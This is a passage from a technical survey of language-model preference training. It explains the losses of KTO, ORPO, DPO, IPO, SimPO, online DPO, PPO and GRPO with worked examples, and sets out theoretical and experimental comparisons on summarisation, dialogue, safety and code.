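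KTO's value function takes its shape from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value uncertain gains and losses. People judge an outcome against a reference point, respond less to each further dollar, and weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. With the median parameter values from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, a gain of $z$ dollars has a value of $z^{0.88}$ and a loss of $z$ dollars has a value of $-2.25\, z^{0.88}$. Winning 100 dollars therefore has a value of about 58, and losing 100 dollars has a value of about −129.

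KTO puts a response's log-ratio, $\ell$, in the place of money. The power curve made training numerically unstable, so a logistic curve replaces it. The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell)\big)\big] & \text{if it is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

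The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two classes. Suppose the two summaries from before now have separate labels, with $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and both weights equal to 1. The loss has fallen from 0.5 to $1 - \sigma(0.1) \approx 0.48$ for the good summary and from 0.5 to $1 - \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.40$ for the bad one.

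If the policy raised the good summary's probability through a change that also moved the policy away from the reference everywhere else, $z_0$ would rise too. At $z_0 = 2$, the good summary's loss would be back at 0.5. To make progress, the policy has to raise the probability of good responses by more than it drifts from the reference overall.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling from the policy, the slow step that direct methods avoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the next prompt's response, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. The estimate is biased, and no gradient flows through it. If SFT has already used the same desirable responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, so the team can set it to zero.

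DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, whereas KTO's gradient is largest when $\ell = z_0$ and shrinks in both directions. With $\beta = 0.1$, a desirable response whose log-ratio lies 40 below the reference point has about a fourteenth of the maximum influence in KTO, while a DPO pair with a gap of −40 has a weight of 0.98. This makes KTO less sensitive to wrong labels, since a badly misjudged example may be mislabeled. But KTO may also ignore examples that are hard but correctly labeled, so Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest countering this with a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

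The class weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, the recommended setting keeps $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. A team with 2,000 approved summaries and 10,000 rejected ones would set $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 5 and 7.5. This range gives good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones, whereas loss aversion in prospect theory gives losses more weight than gains. Prospect theory is therefore better seen as a source of the design than as a justification for it. For tasks such as avoiding toxic text, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that weighting bad examples more heavily may work better.

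To use KTO on preference pairs, a team splits each pair, labeling the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable, so the roughly 92,000 Reddit pairs yield about 184,000 examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive, and it discards information. The slightly worse of two excellent summaries is labeled undesirable, even if it is better than the preferred summary in a pair of poor ones. But KTO doesn't need examples that come in matched pairs. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers removed up to 90% of the desirable examples, adjusted the weights, and still got a better model than DPO produced with the full set of pairs.

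"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also tests which parts of the loss matter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with standard KTO on the preference dataset UltraFeedback scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the reference point lowered the score to 49.5%. Replacing the logistic curve with its logarithm instead, the function in DPO's loss, lowered it to 42.5%. These parts of the design seem to matter for mathematics, but mathematics accuracy is a poor proxy for how readers would judge a summary.

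KTO also usually works best with a learning rate two to ten times DPO's. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the suggested defaults are 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate can easily put one of them at a disadvantage.

### ORPO: preference training inside SFT

DPO normally starts from an SFT model. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) tested how SFT affects rejected responses by fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses from a dialogue dataset. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the preferred ones. SFT had taught the model the general style of the dialogues, which both kinds of response share, and its loss doesn't penalize rejected responses.

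ORPO adds that penalty and does the whole job in one stage. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, that is, the exponential of their average log-probability. The odds of the response are $P/(1-P)$, and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)/(1 - P(y_w \mid x))}{P(y_l \mid x)/(1 - P(y_l \mid x))}\right).$$

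The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response. Suppose $P$ is 0.5 for the preferred summary and 0.25 for the other. The odds are 1 and 1/3, so the odds ratio is 3. Then $\sigma(\log 3) = 0.75$, and the preference term before weighting is $-\log 0.75 \approx 0.29$. Hong and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. With that weight, the preference term adds 0.029 to the loss and the SFT term adds $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a small correction for preferences.

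Without averaging over tokens, the odds would be almost the same as the probability. For example, a 40-token summary with a mean token probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about one in a trillion, which makes $1 - P$ practically 1.

Hong and colleagues use odds in ORPO because, they argue, a plain probability ratio would suppress the rejected response too strongly in a model that is still learning the task. In the example above, with the preferred summary at 0.5, an odds ratio of 3 requires the rejected summary's probability to fall to 0.25, whereas a probability ratio of 3 requires it to fall to 0.17.

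The gradient of the preference term has a weight like DPO's, equal to one divided by one plus the odds ratio, or 0.25 in the example. Each response's gradient also has a factor of $1/(1-P)$, which is 2 for the preferred summary and 1.33 for the other. This factor grows as $P$ rises, although Hong and colleagues describe it as amplifying the gradient when a response is unlikely. When they repeated their dialogue experiment with ORPO and $\lambda = 1$, the preferred responses became more likely, much as they had under SFT, while the rejected ones became less likely.

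### Data, memory and restraint

| | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Preference pairs | Single responses marked good or bad | Preference pairs |
| Models in memory | Policy and reference policy | Policy and reference policy | Policy |
| Usual start | SFT model | SFT model, or a strong pretrained model | Pretrained model |
| What restrains the policy | Log-ratios to the reference, scaled by $\beta$ | Log-ratios to the reference, $\beta$ and the reference point $z_0$ | The SFT term on preferred responses |

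PPO needs four models for the same job. ORPO has the lightest load, with two forward passes per pair instead of DPO's four.

The last row of the table matters most for transfer. PPO measures divergence on responses the policy has just written and penalizes it at every update, whereas DPO makes no such measurement. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training, and see this as the reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO. How far a DPO policy drifts therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as on $\beta$.

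Suppose the team first runs SFT on news summaries and then trains on the Reddit pairs. DPO and KTO use the news-trained model as their reference, but they compute log-ratios only for text in the Reddit dataset, so their losses don't directly penalize changes in the policy's news summaries. PPO with news prompts would apply its KL penalty to those summaries. ORPO has no reference policy to keep it near the news-trained model, and its SFT term trains the model to reproduce the preferred Reddit summaries. It would probably overwrite more of what the model learned from the news summaries, though a low learning rate could limit the damage.

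Two relatives of DPO appear in many comparisons. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error,

$$\left(\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

which pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, set by the constant $\tau$, instead of widening it without end. Its purpose, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), is to stop the policy from becoming deterministic, which can happen under DPO. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, exactly the gap between +2 and −3 in the worked example, so IPO would leave that pair alone while DPO would go on pushing it apart.

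Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference policy, uses $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token as the implied reward, and requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the other response's by a set margin. Meng and colleagues found that its policies nevertheless stayed close to the starting model. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. Those conditions may not hold for a dataset as narrow as Reddit summaries.

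### Direct losses on fresh responses

Nothing in the DPO loss requires old data. The formula needs two responses and a verdict, and both responses can come from the current policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out online DPO as a loop:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
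4. Apply the DPO loss to these pairs.
5. Start again with new responses from the updated policy.

The preference can also come from a second language model. In the online AI feedback described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the policy writes two responses and the second model picks the better one. The update treats the sampled responses as fixed data, just as offline DPO treats stored ones. Some teams work in longer rounds. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them and the original response. DPO then trains the model on these data, and the trained model starts the next round.

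Online DPO with a reward model is similar to GRPO. From the earlier group of four summaries, online DPO would pair the first with the third, the only two to which GRPO gives non-zero advantages. Like GRPO, it would respond as strongly to a tiny difference in scores as to a large one, because it uses only their order. However, DPO's weight then shrinks as the gap in log-ratios widens, while GRPO's advantages depend only on the scores.

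PPO's clipped loss can also be used on stored pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this by giving each preferred response a reward of +1 and each rejected one a reward of −1. They tested models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, and the method performed as well as DPO on all but the largest.

A team with Reddit labels and unlabelled news articles can use the articles in online DPO, but not in offline DPO. The policy summarises the articles, and a reward model trained on the Reddit pairs chooses between the summaries. But this has the same weakness as PPO and GRPO, because the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a variant of DPO that learned from a weak annotator model scored 61.3 on a dialogue dataset when the annotator labelled stored pairs, and 55.1 when it labelled the policy's own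 fresh responses. The fresh responses differed markedly from the stored ones, and the annotator could not easily distinguish one fresh response from another.

With a better judge, fresh responses can help a great deal. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions with online and offline versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO. The online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline versions. The gap closed when they kept the offline data but modified the losses, regularly updating the reference policy to a recent copy of the policy and clipping each token's log-ratio. This worked only with stored responses to which the starting model already assigned a fairly high probability. Summaries from a very different source might not meet that condition. An experiment that compares offline DPO with online GRPO therefore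 changes both the loss and the source of the responses, so its result can't be attributed to either one alone.

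## What theory predicts about performance, transfer and diversity

DPO's loss comes from the objective that PPO maximises, so under ideal conditions the two methods should produce the same policy. Theorists usually compare DPO with an idealised version of PPO ("PPO-style training"), which fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then finds the policy that exactly maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. Their results differ mainly in which ideal conditions they drop.

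### Conditions for a shared optimum

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if:

- both use the same pairs, the same reference policy and the same $\beta$;
- the reward model can express exactly the reward functions that the policy can imply through its log-ratios;
- both optimisations succeed completely;
- the network can represent the policy that best fits the pairs.

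The proof holds for any number of pairs, but it guarantees only that the two routes produce the same policy, which may be a bad one. That policy is the best one by the judges' true preferences only if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the pairs determine the reward of every response that matters.

DPO and PPO both suffer when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, judges prefer summary A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, but A to C only half the time. If the dataset contains all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives A and B the same reward and C about 0.41 less. If it lacks the A–C comparisons, A comes out 0.41 above B, and if A–C comparisons dominate, B comes out above A. The ranking thus depends on which pairs the team collected. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a single best policy for any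 such preferences, provided that the data and the reference policy give every response some probability. PPO's reward model minimises the same kind of loss on the same pairs, so its ranking depends on the choice of pairs in the same way.

### Responses missing from the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, constructed a very small example in which DPO and PPO behave differently. It has three possible responses and a dataset of one preference pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. The reference policy never produces $y_3$.

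| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One possible DPO result | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO-style result | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, however small $a$ is. A policy that produces $y_3$ nine times in ten and $y_1$ otherwise therefore has the same loss as one that always produces $y_1$. PPO-style training can't arrive at the first policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies PPO-style training can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

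The contrast depends heavily on the reference policy giving $y_3$ zero probability, whereas real language models give every response some probability. If the reference policy produced $y_3$ once in a hundred times, a reward model that scored $y_3$ very highly would fit the single pair just as well as a sensible one. PPO-style training would then arrive at the bad policy too, as the equivalence proof requires. Xu and colleagues accept that reward models can overrate unseen responses, but they favor PPO because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy samples, including $y_3$. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, this penalty kept the unseen responses rare.

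Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-response example also requires judges who never disagree and a reward that is arbitrarily wrong. Their version requires neither. The reference policy still covers only $y_1$ and $y_2$, but DPO's implied rewards for these two are each too low by the same small amount. If that error is 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, both probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$, and the missing 10% goes to $y_3$. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, so the policy's score on the shared objective is minus infinity.

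### What each method needs from its data

From this example Song and colleagues build a general result about coverage. A reference policy covers another policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt and response. Global coverage requires one constant for all possible policies. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's own responses. DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most of the order of $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and PPO-style training's is at most of the order of $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The local constant can't exceed the global one, so the guarantee for PPO-style training is never worse.

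Local coverage is enough for PPO-style training because the trained policy stays close to the reference policy. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, which teams can ensure by clipping them, the trained policy's divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO's implied reward is a log-ratio, which is unbounded. Raheja and Pochhi say that online methods need coverage only of the optimal policy. This is weaker than the condition that Song and colleagues prove sufficient, and Song and colleagues suspect that it isn't enough.

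Neither bound yields a useful number for a language model. If the reference policy gives a 40-token summary a probability of one in a trillion, the global constant is at least a trillion. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on divergence is 20, which allows a policy to make one response nearly 500 million times as likely as before. The theorems show which guarantee is better, but this doesn't ensure a better result on any particular dataset.

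Song and colleagues tested this mechanism by keeping DPO's loss on the stored pairs and adding a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy. They called the combination hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). On the Reddit summaries, with three seeds, adding the penalty raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 46.4% and cut its KL divergence from 45 to 27. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. The lack of restraint on fresh responses therefore explains part of DPO's weakness, but not all of it, because HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had in earlier work with a similar set-up. Because the added penalty needs only prompts, a team could compute it on unlabelled news articles while taking its preferences from Reddit.

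### Why a preferred response can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave a margin of 0.5. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same margin, $0.1 \times (-5) - 0.1 \times (-10) = 0.5$, so the pair has the same loss and weight. But the preferred summary is now about 1/148 as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected one about 1/22,000 as likely, with the lost probability going to summaries outside the pair.

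Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as the loss falls. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The effect appears even with one prompt and one-token answers. When the researchers trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

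The cause is the way a network scores tokens. Its last layer holds one vector for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the network's internal state. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels. In an example with invented numbers, "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5), where the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for emphasis. If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (0, −1), which has no negation component. A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −1 and "Yes" by +0.5.

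For longer responses, similarity between the internal states matters as well. With $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the sums of those states over the preferred and rejected responses, Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

They sorted the UltraFeedback preference dataset by this score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating two responses didn't predict the effect.

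In a safety experiment, displacement sharply reduced how often two chat models refused unsafe requests, even though they were being trained to refuse them. The training used pairs of the models' own responses. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented it, but refusal rates rose less than with the filtered data. ORPO includes an SFT term, which should protect it to some degree, but Razin and colleagues left ORPO and KTO for later work.

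A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a fault. Suppose the stored pairs compare three-sentence summaries with two-sentence ones, readers prefer the shorter, and the model learns that each sentence removed is worth one point of reward. If the reference policy writes one, two or three sentences equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under that reward writes one sentence 87% of the time and two sentences only 12% of the time. Two-sentence summaries fall from a third of outputs to 12% because the model has extrapolated the preference for shorter summaries beyond the stored pairs. This is an improvement only if readers like one-sentence summaries even more than two-sentence ones.

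Song and colleagues simulated both outcomes. In the first simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the preference pairs covered only half of them, excluding the best one. Both online reinforcement learning and DPO made the preferred responses in those pairs less likely and the unseen best response more likely. In the second, the responses shared no features. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but the pairs contained no information about which of those were good.

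### When a separate reward model helps

A reward model learns only from the stored preference pairs, so its labels for the policy's new samples contain no new human judgement. Swamy and colleagues point out that training a reward model first can therefore lose information about preferences but can't add any, which makes the success of online training puzzling.

They studied the puzzle on the Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the DPO loss throughout so that only the data differed. The offline version trained on the stored pairs. The online version sampled 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same pairs picked the best and the worst. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the difference stayed about the same when the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

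Several common explanations didn't fit the results. Both versions used the same regulariser, so weaker regularisation can't account for the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples merely made optimisation easier. The benefit of online training didn't depend on varied data for the reward model either, since a round of it still improved an offline DPO policy when all the stored responses came from a single SFT model.

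Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model then has a simple function to learn, and the second stage searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO has to learn the policy directly, and this is harder because the policy must value unfinished text. At the optimum, the value of an opening is

$$q = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

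where the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy would finish the response. Suppose a finished summary earns 1 or 0 and $\beta = 0.5$. An opening that the reference policy completes well half the time has a value of 0.72. If it completes the same opening well once in a hundred times, the value is 0.03. A reward model needs to learn only the 1 and the 0, while DPO must also learn the reference policy's habits.

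If this is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Tests on two such tasks fit this prediction. When summaries were only two words long, leaving almost no unfinished text to value, online training added about one percentage point at most. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, because any judge would need to know that summary. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked good summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that the reward is simple. However, the evidence comes from one kind of task. The prediction that the online advantage should disappear with enough preference data also remains untested, and the advantage showed no sign of shrinking over the range tried.

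In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method should perform better when one of the networks is too limited. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and score policies by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can express the best policy** | Tie | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
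| **Policy network is too limited** | PPO-style training does at least as well, sometimes better | Depends on which learned reward is more accurate |

DPO should therefore perform better when the policy network is capable but the reward model is poor. When the reward model is good but the policy network is limited, even online DPO can't always match PPO-style training, which finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO may settle on a different one. If both networks are limited in exactly the same way, PPO-style training and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

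Experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large agreed with this pattern. PPO-style training did better than online DPO when the researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and worse when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. In practice, reward models are often smaller than the policy, as with InstructGPT. Whether this favours DPO depends on how complicated the true reward is. For summaries, the results of Swamy and colleagues suggest that a small reward model is enough.

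Shi and colleagues also compare how many preference pairs reward learning and DPO need. Suppose the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, reward learning can then reduce its error to about $k \log d / n$, whereas in their two-token example DPO's error is at least about $d/n$, because the value of unfinished text also depends on the other features. They cite a measurement in which $k$ was between 4.2% and 7.5% of $d$. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constants, this makes DPO's error roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times as large. The better rate also assumes a computationally intensive search over subsets of features. For the faster estimator they consider, the guarantee is no better than $d/n$ once there are enough pairs for DPO's lower bound to apply. Reward learning plausibly needs fewer pairs, and reward models did rank pairs better than DPO in their tests with 1,000 to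 9,000 pairs, but the theorem doesn't establish a large reduction for neural networks.

### GRPO as a comparison of pairs

The resemblance between GRPO and DPO has a formal basis. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's update consists entirely of pairwise comparisons. Suppose $m$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct and $n$ are wrong. Standardising the rewards gives each correct response an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Let $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ be the average gradients of the log-probability for the correct and wrong responses. Without clipping or the KL term, the update direction is

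$$\frac{1}{G}\left(m\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{m}}\;\bar s^{+} - n\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{n}}\;\bar s^{-}\right) = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar s^{+} - \bar s^{-}\big).$$

This averages over all pairs of one correct and one wrong response, and each pair contributes the same difference of gradients as in DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) calls the two methods equivalent up to positive weighting. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar form that keeps the clipping, and *SPS* (2026) credits an earlier version to Wu and colleagues.

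GRPO's weight is 0.5 when half of 16 responses are correct and 0.24 when only one is. Unlike DPO's weight, it doesn't shrink as the policy separates a given pair, so the two methods update the policy in similar directions but stop at different points.

In practice, small groups may therefore be enough. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Wu and colleagues found that groups of 2 matched the average performance of groups of 16 with one-eighth as many samples. But both samples in a group of 2 get the same reward half the time when the success rate is 50%, and 82% of the time when it is 10%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that training fluctuated more with groups of 2 than with groups of 4 or 8.

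A learned reward model rarely gives just pass-or-fail scores, so the formula no longer applies to groups larger than two. It still applies to groups of two because the advantages are still +1 and −1. The pairwise form also helps explain the earlier result that PPO's clipped loss worked about as well as DPO on stored pairs for most model sizes. The contrast between a good and a bad response gives a usable update direction even when neither came from the current policy. The two families then differ mostly in where the responses come from.

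### The best policy is already narrow

Optimizing the shared objective can reduce diversity even when training works as intended. Suppose a prompt has two answers that the reference policy finds equally likely, one with a reward 0.5 higher than the other, and $\beta = 0.1$. At the optimum, the better answer is $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as the other, so the policy gives them about 99% and 1% of the time, respectively. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, judges prefer the better answer only 62% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the policy would split 62 to 38, matching the judges' preferences. Without any penalty, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer, an outcome known as preference collapse.

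Reverse KL alone doesn't cause collapse, although it is a common explanation. The penalty used here is reverse KL because it averages over the policy's own responses. Reverse KL has a reputation for concentrating on one mode and ignoring the rest, which comes from cases where a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one. Here the optimum has an exact formula, and reverse KL leaves it broad whenever $\beta$ is large relative to the reward differences. Switching to forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses, doesn't rule out collapse. In the two-answer example, forward KL gives a less extreme split of 91 to 9 at $\beta = 0.1$, but it also gives 99 to 1 at $\beta = 0.01$. The direction of the KL divergence does affect how fast the policy narrows as $\beta$ falls.

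When two answers earn equal reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives them 90% and 10%, so does the optimum. Preference training therefore doesn't restore variety lost in SFT unless the reward favours the rarer answer.

At the same $\beta$ and with the same learned reward, PPO-style training and DPO have the same optimum and so the same diversity. GRPO differs because it standardises rewards. If two equally likely answers differ by only 0.05 in reward, PPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would settle at probabilities of 62% and 38%, but GRPO pushes towards the slightly better answer as hard as if it were far better. GRPO should therefore lose more diversity when answers are nearly equal in quality.

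DPO may keep more variety than PPO because it gives probability to unseen responses. In the three-response example, the PPO-style policy always gives the same answer, while the DPO policy splits its probability between $y_1$ and the unseen $y_3$. DPO would therefore score higher on diversity even if $y_3$ were nonsense.

### From theory to experiments

The theorems above don't cover the move from Reddit to news, because they assume that test and training prompts come from the same distribution. A preference learned on Reddit carries over only if the features behind it affect preferences the same way in both places. This is probably true of accuracy but not of chattiness. We can't tell from theory alone whether a reward model or a policy learns features that transfer better.

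Exact optimisation is also unrealistic. If a good summary has a probability of one in a billion under the starting policy, PPO and GRPO will almost certainly never sample it, so they can't reward it directly. DPO can raise its probability if it is in a stored pair.

With those limits in mind, the theory still makes predictions that experiments could contradict:

- Offline DPO should drift further from its reference policy than PPO does at a similar win rate, and a KL penalty on fresh responses should reduce the drift.
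- PPO's advantage on news should rise and fall with the reward model's accuracy on news summaries. If that accuracy is poor enough, DPO should win.
- Online DPO should come closer to PPO than offline DPO does, unless the policy network is too small for the task.
- Both families should produce less varied responses than the SFT model, and more so at a low $\beta$. A comparison of their diversity is fair only if $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards match.
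- The choice of SFT data should matter in much the same way for PPO and DPO. If SFT on news makes a journalistic summary a hundred times as likely relative to a chatty one, the optimum for a given reward shifts by the same factor of a hundred under either method.

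## Direct comparisons on the tasks the models were trained for

The simplest experiment trains two copies of the same model on the same preference labels, each with a different method, and tests both on the task they were trained for. Keeping everything else equal is hard. The source of the responses usually changes along with the algorithm, researchers may tune one method more carefully than the other, and two PPO implementations can differ in details that affect the score more than the choice between PPO and DPO does.

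### PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and code

In early 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, while well-known products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. Xu and colleagues, whose theoretical argument favoured PPO, also tested experimentally whether PPO's weak benchmark results came from the method or from how people ran it.

For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. PPO led iterative DPO, which trains in rounds on fresh responses, by a smaller margin of 36% to 28%.

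The safety experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO produced safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Further SFT on the dataset's own safe responses raised DPO's rate to 71.8% but hardly changed PPO's. Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's rate to 80.8%, and then removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. But that last step cut DPO's helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86, while PPO scored 4.47 after the same additional SFT. Iterative DPO became as safe as PPO but stayed much less helpful.

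The methods differed most on programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, each 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Offline DPO solved none because its output had degenerated into meaningless fragments. PPO's reward came from running the model's own programs against tests, while offline DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset and got no feedback on programs it wrote itself. Offline DPO's score therefore reflects the data and the feedback as well as the loss. Iterative DPO learned from test results on the model's own programs, so its low score is stronger evidence against DPO.

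PPO needed three adjustments to get these results. The table shows the effect of adding them one at a time. The dialogue column gives the average score from a separate reward model, and the other columns give the share of problems that at least one of 5 or 1,000 programs solved.

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory problems (5 programs) | CodeContests (1,000 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
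| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. On APPS, another set of programming problems, a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and none otherwise. Without rescaling, the size of an update would depend on the arbitrary choice of 10 points. Larger batches make each update less noisy by averaging over more samples. The third adjustment replaces the frozen reference policy with a slowly moving average of the policy's own weights, so the KL penalty restrains sudden changes but allows the large change over the whole run that Xu and colleagues consider necessary for hard tasks.

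Iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory APPS problems, nearly twice as many as basic PPO, so without the adjustments to PPO, DPO would have looked much better for code. On dialogue, PPO outperformed iterative DPO even without the adjustments, with a reward of 0.706 compared with 0.678. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On the same APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model scored 29.4%, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%.

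### The algorithm beside the data and the reward model

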